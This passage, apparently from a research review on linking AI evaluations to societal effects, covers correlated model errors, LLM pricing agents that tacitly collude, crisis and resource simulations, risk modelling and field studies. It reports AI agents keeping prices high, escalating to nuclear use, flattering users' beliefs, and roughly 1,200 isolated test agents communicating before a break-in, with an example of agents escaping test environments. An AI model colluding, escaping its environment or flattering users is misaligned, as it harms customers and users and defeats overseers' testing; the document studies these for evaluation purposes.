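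A small example shows why this happens. Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, two firms with separate human evaluators hire people worth 143 and 105 on average, for a total of 248. Two firms with the algorithm hire people worth 147 and 100, for a total of 247. The first firm chooses better with the algorithm, but the second has to take the runner-up from the same list instead of using a separate ranking. Neither firm switches back to its evaluator, because switching alone would lower its own average from 123.6 to 122.9.

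The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 61 percent of the time. The theorem proves that such a loss can occur, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow advice in this way. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its assumptions, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. Even when total welfare stays high, every firm can still reject the same people.

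### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues checked whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice exams. The researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

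When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average on one leaderboard of 71 models. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly longer lists of options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of their shared failures, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

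Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are usually more plausible than others, and people taking the same exam would also cluster on those. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the pattern among the best models, since two models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong and counted as sharing an error. The models' errors are still far from independent, but the exam may account for part of the 60 percent.

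Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs against real job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had decided independently, that share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the firms were right to reject them.

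The results differ when each firm has one vacancy to fill. Firms that use the same model pursue the same favourites, who can then pick the employer they like best. In the simulation, hired applicants therefore got jobs they liked better on average when all firms shared a model, though this average excludes applicants nobody hired. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was then about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

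In the markets that used language models, firms did worst at hiring the most suitable people when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix of models. A regulator that required firms to use diverse models for diversity's own sake might therefore lead some firms to use worse ones.

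Tests of individual models can reveal correlated errors if testers keep the answers to each question, not just an average score. Leaderboards already put the same questions to many models, so they could publish how often each pair gets the same questions wrong without running a new experiment. Correlated errors also affect tests that use AI judges. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one.

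### Do different models write the same things?

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers measure how similar models' answers are. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who see such similar text every day will come to think more alike.

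The meaning of a 0.8 score depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, but they share neither a topic nor a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So a good part, but not all, of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

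Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that the models are varied. In the original study's data, 90 percent of the metaphors about time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human comparison, nobody can say whether AI narrows the range of ideas or reproduces a range that was already narrow.

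The prompt also matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected imagery or told models to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A company could build such instructions into its product, but a user who types a plain request into an ordinary chatbot will probably get the most common idea, the river.

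### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Systems can make correlated errors without ever affecting one another. When systems respond to each other's actions, a group can also produce outcomes that no member would produce alone. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) by having separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two simulated firms.

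Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw both firms' prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It wrote notes for its next turn and then chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a machine. The agents could not exchange messages.

With the demand formula in the experiment, the competitive price is about 1.47. At this price, neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices they set. One version repeated that the agent should protect profits, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. Another stated that a lower price usually sells more, and agents given it set an average price of 1.69, roughly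 halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so they already knew this without being told.

The agents' plans suggested a possible reason. Only 239 of the about 88,000 sentences in them mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts over several rounds, which is how human cartels can hold together without an explicit agreement.

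Fish and colleagues picked GPT-4 because it did best in a test where a single firm set prices with no competitor. That test identified a competent model but could not show how two such models would affect customers. When they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions, the average price was 1.79, about 22 percent above the competitive level, so two years of progress had not removed the effect.

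### Which changes bring prices down?

A simple calculation explains why such arrangements can be fragile. Suppose each firm earns $\pi_c$ per round while both keep prices high. A firm that undercuts earns $\pi_d$ once, after which both compete and earn $\pi_*$. If a firm values next round's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this round's, it keeps its price high only if

$$\delta\ge\frac{\pi_d-\pi_c}{\pi_d-\pi_*}$$

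With profits of 10, 14 and 6, the threshold is 0.5. A firm that cares less than that about the future will undercut its rival, even if the rival is patient. The threat of retaliation also depends on whether firms can see each other's prices, because a firm that can't may not notice that its rival has undercut it.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They varied the agents' patience by instructing them to maximise profit over shorter or longer periods.

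| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One language model and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
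| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of variety lowered prices, but pairing a large model with a small one did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached even higher prices than two, though more slowly. With five sellers, the high prices did not last.

When Fish and colleagues told agents that early profit was preferable to later profit, the average price barely changed, staying at about 1.69. This result may differ from that of Keppo and colleagues because the instruction still mentioned profits "over many periods", while Keppo and colleagues changed the period itself. Economists describe patience with a single number, but that number does not translate into a single instruction for a language model, so a regulator could not rely on such an instruction to keep prices down.

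In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the comparison of instructions using DeepSeek-V3.1. Profit-focused instructions again led to higher prices, though further from the monopoly level than with GPT-4. A written warning reduced prices, but not to the competitive level. Changing the market had a larger effect. Charging the agents expected damages for overpricing brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an active new competitor lowered them further. The behaviour may extend beyond price-setting. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models chose quantities of several goods and divided the markets between themselves, again without direct communication.

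Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. This fits the laboratory finding that similar sellers sustain high prices more easily. It also means that a firm testing the software could see no effect on its margins until all its competitors had adopted it.

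### Shared resources and simulated crises

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the original 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. If each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for each agent to take 12 tons again.

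Even the best model tested kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Talking to one another helped the agents, as did a prompt to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The simulation still separates the ability to calculate a sustainable catch from the ability to keep a group within it, which a test of one model could confuse. An agent might calculate the catch perfectly, and the lake's fish stock could still collapse because the other four agents took too much.

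Two studies tested language models in simulated international crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run eight imaginary countries, with the same model in charge of all eight. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against each other in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. The rules of the game mattered too, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

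These results should worry a government that plans to let a model choose its moves in a crisis. They are weak evidence about what governments would do, or about a model that only advises one official, whose colleagues can reject the advice. The designer of a game also decides which moves are available and what counts as winning, and a game built around nuclear escalation will produce more escalation than ordinary diplomacy does. Payne's finding suggests testers should at least vary the deadline before they describe a model as cautious or aggressive.

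### When separate parts affect one another

The designer of a simulation decides which agents can communicate, but in real use, and even in a test, the designer may be wrong about which ones can. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating during the July OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

When AI agents can communicate, a test of one agent can be a very poor guide to what the group can do. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way out of its test environment each time it runs. A tester who ran it 50 times would probably see no escapes. If 1,200 such agents each ran once in isolation, about 12 would escape. If they could pass messages, with no change in their individual abilities, any agent that found a way out could show it to the other 1,199. The chance that at least one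 would find it is above 99.99 percent.

Products also combine parts that different people tested separately. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how the effects of such parts build up as each passes its output to the next. Its example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's software classifies the combined text as a crisis. The chatbot then gives a response suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report that turns a passing complaint into a case on the employee's record.

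The language model in this example might pass every safety test, because its reply was appropriate to the information it received. The scale of the harm depends on the other parts. If employees send 100,000 ordinary messages a month and the crisis detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the company will file 1,000 mistaken reports each month. One part can also correct another's errors, for instance if a nurse reads each report before the company files it.

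Neumann and Singh divide cascades by component and by stakeholder. The division by stakeholder matters because the model's developer, the detector's supplier and the employer each see and control only their own part, so none of them may be able to find the cause of a failure. They want audits of the whole chain to complement tests of the model. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how common such failures are. Such audits would also be difficult in practice, because six components with five possible settings each give 15,625 combinations, and suppliers can change the settings after the audit. Auditors will have to choose the combinations that matter most, much as testers of a single model choose which dangers to look for.

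### How far can a simulated society be trusted?

Language models can also stand in for people, which lets researchers simulate a whole town or electorate. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reviewed 74 recent studies of language-model agents in social simulations. They use "micro-to-macro validity gap" to describe how flaws in individual agents' answers carry over into the simulated group's behaviour, where they can grow or push the agents to act alike.

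For example, suppose that 60 percent of real people with a certain background support a policy, and that a model always gives the most likely answer for someone with that background. Each answer is the best available guess about one person, but a hundred simulated people will all support the policy, and a researcher may report a consensus that does not exist. Adding more agents does not help, because they all make the same guess. The employers in the hiring example have the same problem.

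Such mistakes are harder to notice when agents converse fluently, because it is easy to assume that agents that sound like people also decide like people. Taillandier and colleagues think these simulations work well for training games and can be useful for exploring hypotheses. They ask that a simulated pattern used as a hypothesis hold up across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models, and that real evidence could prove it wrong. They think the methods can't support precise forecasts, such as election results. They also warn that a carefully built simulated city can make the simulated people in it seem more credible than they should.

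The gap matters less when the simulated agent is the system that firms will actually use. In a pricing experiment, the model represents a language model that sets prices, so researchers don't have to assume that it behaves like a human manager, though they still have to make assumptions about the market. In a crisis simulation, the model usually stands in for a government, so both the players and the setting are open to doubt.

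| Group result | Reworded instructions | Different models | Different rules or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar sellers reach high prices | Prices stay high, but the size of the effect changes | Holds for GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and two DeepSeek models | Weakens with unequal data or patience; nearly disappears with five sellers |
| Agents use up a shared resource | Less often with a prompt to imagine everyone doing the same | Varied widely among models in 2024 | More often without communication |
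| Simulated countries escalate | Not settled by these studies | Appears in older and newer models | Depends strongly on deadlines for at least one model |

The finding about two sellers has the best support. Three research teams have reproduced it, and a plausible mechanism explains both when it appears and when it fades. The size of the markup, such as 22 percent, depends largely on the set-up. The escalation results have come up often enough to justify caution about letting a model make decisions, but the frequency of nuclear use in a game is not an estimate of its probability in the real world.

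Before releasing a model, a developer could run the two-seller experiment at little cost, with copies of the model competing against each other and against rival models. The developer would learn whether the model tends to keep prices high when its competitors do, but not how many sellers in a given town will use the model, what instructions they will write, or whether a fifth competitor will open a shop there.

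## What can connect a test score to an effect on society?

Further testing of a model cannot supply many of the facts needed to connect a test score to an effect on society, such as how many shops in a town let the model set their prices. Researchers have looked for such facts by modeling how a capability could lead to harm, measuring how well a society could cope, and studying records of what happens once people have the technology.

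### Modelling the route to harm

The EU's code of practice tells companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify which methods qualify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has not agreed on which methods qualify either, and compares two proposals. Malcolm Murray and Krystal Jackson, who led the work on the proposals, both helped write the comparison, so it is well informed but not independent.

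Murray and colleagues build scenarios from a representative set of attackers, targets and methods. They break each scenario into how often somebody tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt 200 ransomware attacks on hospitals a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Experts then look at a model's score on a hacking benchmark and judge that criminals using the model would succeed 8 percent of the time. That raises the expected loss to $32 million, so the model adds $12 million a year. In practice, the experts give a range for each number, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to show how much the total could vary.

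The benchmark score affects this calculation only through an expert's opinion of what it means for a real hospital. Jackson and colleagues think risk modelers rely on experts partly to make up for evaluations that don't measure what risk models need. Few people know both the field and current AI, so some researchers have asked language models to stand in for the experts and estimate the danger of their own technology.

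Jackson proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each box in the diagram has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of its causes. This helps when the steps of an attack depend on one another. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 3 percent. But if the same underlying skill decides every step, an attacker who completes one will complete the rest, and the chance is 50 percent. Most current risk models assume the steps are independent. A network can represent the dependence, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which nobody has data for.

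A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, but many structural risks involve feedback loops. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people's earnings affect their influence over the state, and that influence affects their earnings. A modeller can represent this by giving each variable a separate node for each year, so that earnings in 2027 affect influence in 2028, which affects earnings in 2029. A model with twelve variables would then need 120 nodes to cover ten years. Scenario models have a similar weakness, since most describe one attack against one fixed defence.

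Jackson and colleagues focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They exclude job losses, though they think some of the same questions of method would arise there.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sketches a pathway for gradual loss of control but gives no probabilities. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing their autonomy. The steps in between follow the gradual disempowerment scenario. There is little for a developer to remove, because the general capabilities that make up the hazard are also the benefit that almost everyone wants.

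A chart of hazard, event and consequence has to name a single event, which fits labour displacement poorly. "AI displaces human labour" would be millions of decisions by employers over many years, and the most important question for a forecaster is how fast they would come. The paper compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares before prices recovered, all within half an hour. The comparison is useful because traders had taken years to hand so much of the market to algorithms, but people who lost their work could not count on such a quick recovery.

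### What a perfect test would leave unknown

Even a very simple numerical model shows how much of the uncertainty a capability test can remove. Take the earlier formula for a shift in public opinion:

$$\text{shift}=\text{reach}\times\text{effect}\times\text{persistence}$$

Suppose, using invented ranges, that an AI system will reach between 10 and 50 percent of a population, that it moves each person it reaches by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that 10 to 60 percent of the movement lasts. The average lasting change across the population is then between $0.1\times1\times0.1=0.01$ and $0.5\times3\times0.6=0.9$ points. If a perfect persuasion test showed that the effect on each person reached was exactly 2 points, the average would still range from 0.02 to 0.6 points, because the system's reach and how much of the movement lasts would still be uncertain.

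| What the analyst knows exactly | Possible shift in opinion | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 to 0.9 points | 90 |
| Effect on each person (2 points) | 0.02 to 0.6 points | 30 |
| Reach (30 percent) | 0.03 to 0.54 points | 18 |
| Persistence (35 percent) | 0.035 to 0.525 points | 15 |

The perfect test helps least because the term it measures already had the narrowest range. The order would change with other ranges. For example, if nobody knew whether a conversation moved people by a tenth of a point or by ten points, the test would be the best thing to fund.

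The extremes in the table are also unlikely, since all the unknown terms would have to be at their lowest or highest together. If each term instead varies independently, and equal proportional steps within its range are equally likely, 90% of results fall between 0.03 and 0.34 points. With the effect fixed at 2 points, that range is 0.03 to 0.35. On these assumptions, the analyst learns almost nothing about the size of the total from the perfect test.

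Independence is a doubtful assumption here too. A system may reach half the population because people only glance at it, so a wide reach would go with a small effect on each person. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five terms has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten terms has 45. If a rival campaign could cancel anything from none to all of the shift, the lower end of every range in the table becomes zero.

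Checking such a model against events is harder than building it. Insurers can compare a flood model with a century of floods, but the catastrophes that Jackson and colleagues consider have never happened, and waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose. Models of slow harms are a little easier to check. If a model forecasts hiring for each year, researchers can compare the forecast with actual hiring after the first year, while there is still time to correct the model. Even this is difficult for models of public opinion, because a shift of 0.9 points is well within the margin of error of an ordinary poll.

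Despite most of these problems, risk models can serve the more modest purpose of comparing precautions and choosing what to study next. Two models can give very different estimates of the damage and still show that the same precaution would reduce it most. In the opinion example, halving reach halves the shift, whatever the values of the other terms. A funder with money for one more study can also use the table to see that the study should measure how long the effect lasts.

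### Measuring how well a society could cope

In the invented example of software patches earlier, the danger from faster hacking depended on how quickly customers installed updates. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes gathering facts of this kind for whole countries. The approach comes from the study of floods, epidemics and other disasters, where planners have to judge a community's resilience before anything has gone wrong.

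The framework has three parts. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer from a given risk. Coping capacity is what it can do in the immediate aftermath of a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the longer-term policies that make harm rarer or milder. Since nobody can measure any of these directly, the framework uses indicators as stand-ins. Gandhi and colleagues tried it out on Australia with public data, and some of the figures for cyberattacks were these:

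| Part of the framework | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of businesses with ten or more employees that suffered attacks | 30.5%, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Developers on the software site GitHub, as a stand-in for security professionals | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met the required security practices | 15% in 2024 |

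The exercise identified some plausible weak points, including stockpiles for health emergencies and the lack of screening for orders of synthetic DNA, but it did not show whether Australia is ready. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable figures for other countries. An overall score would also have depended heavily on the choice of indicators. For example, a United Nations agency puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, as a model for others, while 85 percent of the government bodies assessed were failing to follow the required practices. The framework lists the speed of patching, which mattered so much in the earlier example, as an indicator, but the Australian exercise has no figure for it.

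Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to set safeguards, with stricter refusals where defences are weak. That might work for a model that a company runs on its own computers and can adjust by country. It would do little for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker in a well-defended country can target someone in a badly defended one.

So far the framework's indicators cover only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Its designers mention over-reliance on AI and the loss of skills as possible extensions. A version for job losses could measure how long unemployment benefits last, how many months' rent a typical household has saved, and how many places retraining colleges have. But mass unemployment reduces the taxes that pay for unemployment benefits, so a readiness score from a good year might be far too optimistic about a year of heavy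 job losses. The cyber version mostly avoids this problem because a cyberattack usually doesn't reduce the resources available for responding to it.

The framework has also been tried on a company. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted it to assess how firms that deploy AI agents contribute to everyone else's resilience. They searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages under 16 indicators, such as whether customers can halt an agent and whether the company reports incidents publicly.

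Coverage was strongest for kinds of resilience that Microsoft can also sell, such as security products and tools that give each agent a verifiable identity. It was weaker on commitments that might cost the company money, including fixed limits it would not cross and compensation for people whom its agents harm. Simons and colleagues note that one would expect roughly this pattern from any company. They measured what Microsoft publishes rather than what it does. They also have not yet tested whether two people would sort the same passages in the same way, or whether firms with better coverage have fewer incidents. Without evidence of that second link, a high score might just reflect how thoroughly a company communicates.

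### What providers can see after release

Of the three terms in the opinion example, companies know reach best. Suppose a provider counted from its records that its assistant discussed politics with 10 to 12 percent of the population. That count alone would lower the highest possible shift from 0.9 points to about 0.22, a much bigger reduction than the perfect persuasion test achieved.

Anthropic has published such counts in its Economic Index since February 2025. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), used software to sort more than four million conversations with Claude according to a US government list of occupational tasks. Programming and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In 57 percent of cases the user seemed to work with the model,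 for example by learning from it or refining a draft, and in 43 percent the user handed the task over.

This is better evidence of adoption than any benchmark, since it describes tasks people actually brought to the model. It is much weaker evidence about jobs. A student who wants help with a spreadsheet may look like an accountant in the data, and the record doesn't show whether an employer later hires another accountant. To learn more, researchers have to combine such data with employment figures, which have their own problems.

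Conversations can also contain signs of subtler harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In some cases Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. In others it wrote an emotional message to a partner, which the user then seemed to send word for word.

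Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people talked about relationships or how to live. Even at one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse without noticing, as could each of its competitors. This is a rare case where a structural pressure is visible in real data. The rate rose over the period studied, but the study couldn't determine whether the models or the users had changed.

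The word "potential" matters because the software judged only transcripts, and nobody followed up with the users to find out what they believed a month later. Some users who took Claude's advice about a partner would have got the same advice from a friend, but the study had no comparison group to show how many.

Each study also covers only one company's customers. Someone who asks Claude about a tax form and ChatGPT about a divorce appears in two sets of records that nobody combines. Workers whose employer replaced them with AI, or who lost a job to a candidate with a better tool, may not appear in any such records. The provider decides what to count and publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a finding that reflects badly on its product, but outsiders can't check how typical the finding is of the industry.

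### Trials over weeks and releases in stages

Researchers need a comparison to separate AI's effects on people from differences in who uses it. In a 2025 trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages and answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

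The chatbot's voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

That last result attracted the most attention and has the weakest support. The trial randomly assigned how people talked to the chatbot, but they chose how much to talk to it, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one. Another trial could include a group without a chatbot, although volunteers willing to give up AI for a month may become hard to find.

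A trial of individuals also misses interference, such as the loss of study partners when classmates turn to chatbots. Releasing a product to whole communities at different times can deal with this. The researcher compares how an outcome $Y$ changed in places that got the product early with how it changed in places still waiting:

$$\text{effect}=(Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{early}}-Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{early}})-(Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{late}}-Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{late}})$$

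If trust in local news falls from 50 to 44 percent in the early towns and from 51 to 48 percent in the late ones, the estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, assuming trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both.

Facebook accidentally gave researchers an opportunity like this by opening to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the opening dates with student health surveys and found that an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at a college. That effect is small for one student but considerable across a generation. Because the study compared colleges, it could also detect effects on students who never opened an account.

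An AI company could release a new assistant region by region in a random order and publish the schedule beforehand. The method would work less well than it did for Facebook, because people in the waiting regions could use a rival's assistant. The comparison would then show only what the new assistant added to those already available. To measure the effect of AI assistants in general, several companies would have to withhold their assistants from the same regions, and each would lose customers to any company that refused.

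Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose a six-stage method for building field evaluation into ordinary deployment, starting with the people affected. In their example, which is an illustration rather than an experiment, a school is considering a classroom chatbot, and teachers worry that they and their students will rely on it too much. Evaluators turn this worry into behaviour they can observe, such as whether teachers still review material before using it. They then choose suitable tests, analyse the results, report them in terms the school can use, and keep watching for changes.

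Studies of people using AI could measure the slow loss of a skill, which no test of the chatbot would reveal. But Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, complain that local studies rarely share a structure, so nobody can combine their results. They compare present tests to clinical trials and ask for something more like epidemiology, which follows a whole population after a drug goes on sale. Their planned "testing sandbox" would have large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely on realistic tasks, and would record how they adapt the systems or give up on them. This would be a real improvement on a benchmark, but still closer to a trial than to epidemiology, because the participants would know they were taking part and the tasks would stand in for their own work.

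### People whom nobody is measuring

All of these methods work best where there are researchers, good statistics and companies that respond to inquiries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carried out many of the evaluations they discuss and would gain from more demand for audits, but the gap between audits and algorithms is so wide that a few missed studies would hardly change it.

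One of the unpublished audits examined a system that a Latin American government was using to score 3.9 million children for their risk of mistreatment, based on 280 variables. The auditors, who delivered their report in March 2020, concluded that the system largely detected poverty. It might still have scored well on an accuracy test, because the records it learned from had the same bias.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the new AI safety institutes will not fill the gap, since their mandates cover the most advanced models but not the monitoring of systems already in use. The gap matters for structural risk beyond the countries concerned, because a worldwide estimate based on American and European data would leave out places where most work is informal and few people could claim unemployment benefit.

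### Acting before the evidence arrives

Better monitoring also takes time, and adoption continues in the meantime. If the share of firms that use AI for some task doubles every year, and a good study takes three years from design to publication, a study that begins when 5 percent of firms use it will appear when 40 percent do. The Facebook study appeared in 2022, about 18 years after the first colleges joined, by which time the company had almost three billion users. People know least about a technology when they first introduce it. Simons and colleagues quote the political theorist Langdon Winner, who observed in 1980 that this is also when people have the most freedom to choose.

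Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may pay for measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and governments that wait may find the harm entrenched. A rough way to think about it is to compare the cost of acting now, $A$, with the extra loss $L$ that waiting would cause if the harm is real. If $p$ is the probability that it is real, and acting now would prevent the extra loss, then acting is worthwhile when

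$$p\times L>A$$

Suppose that keeping junior training schemes open costs $200 million, and that rebuilding them after they had closed would cost $10 billion. Keeping them open is worthwhile if $p$, the probability that they would otherwise close and have to be rebuilt, is above 2 percent. An analyst who can say only that $p$ is between 5 and 40 percent can still recommend acting, because the whole range is above 2 percent. If the range were 0.5 to 10 percent, it would include the 2 percent threshold, and more research would be worth paying for as long as it arrived before the schemes closed.

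In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document says that studying downstream impacts is the most direct way to learn about emerging risks, and that current research greatly neglects it. It also acknowledges that the consequences are too diffuse to describe with high confidence. It recommends starting with small, controlled field tests and widening them gradually, as drug companies do, and borrowing foresight methods from nuclear safety and aviation. The participants added resilience to their list as a separate area of research, reasoning that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient.

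The meeting covered technical research, so it did not settle who should pay for any of this or who could make a company slow down its release. Still, the comparison with medicine shows what is missing. An AI company can put a model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a week, without first having to finish early trials as a drug company must before selling a new drug widely.

Some warning signs are quick and easy to collect. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that posts about attachment to and emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on a Reddit forum nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. Such posts can help researchers decide where to start a proper study half a year sooner, but they can't show how common a harm is, and the people who write them are not typical of ChatGPT users.

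If researchers don't record how things were before AI at the start, they can't collect that evidence later. Jackson and colleagues warn that cyberattacks without AI will become increasingly hard to find, which will make it harder to estimate what AI has added. The same problem will arise in schools that never tested how well pupils wrote before they had chatbots, and in firms that didn't record how long juniors took to learn the job.
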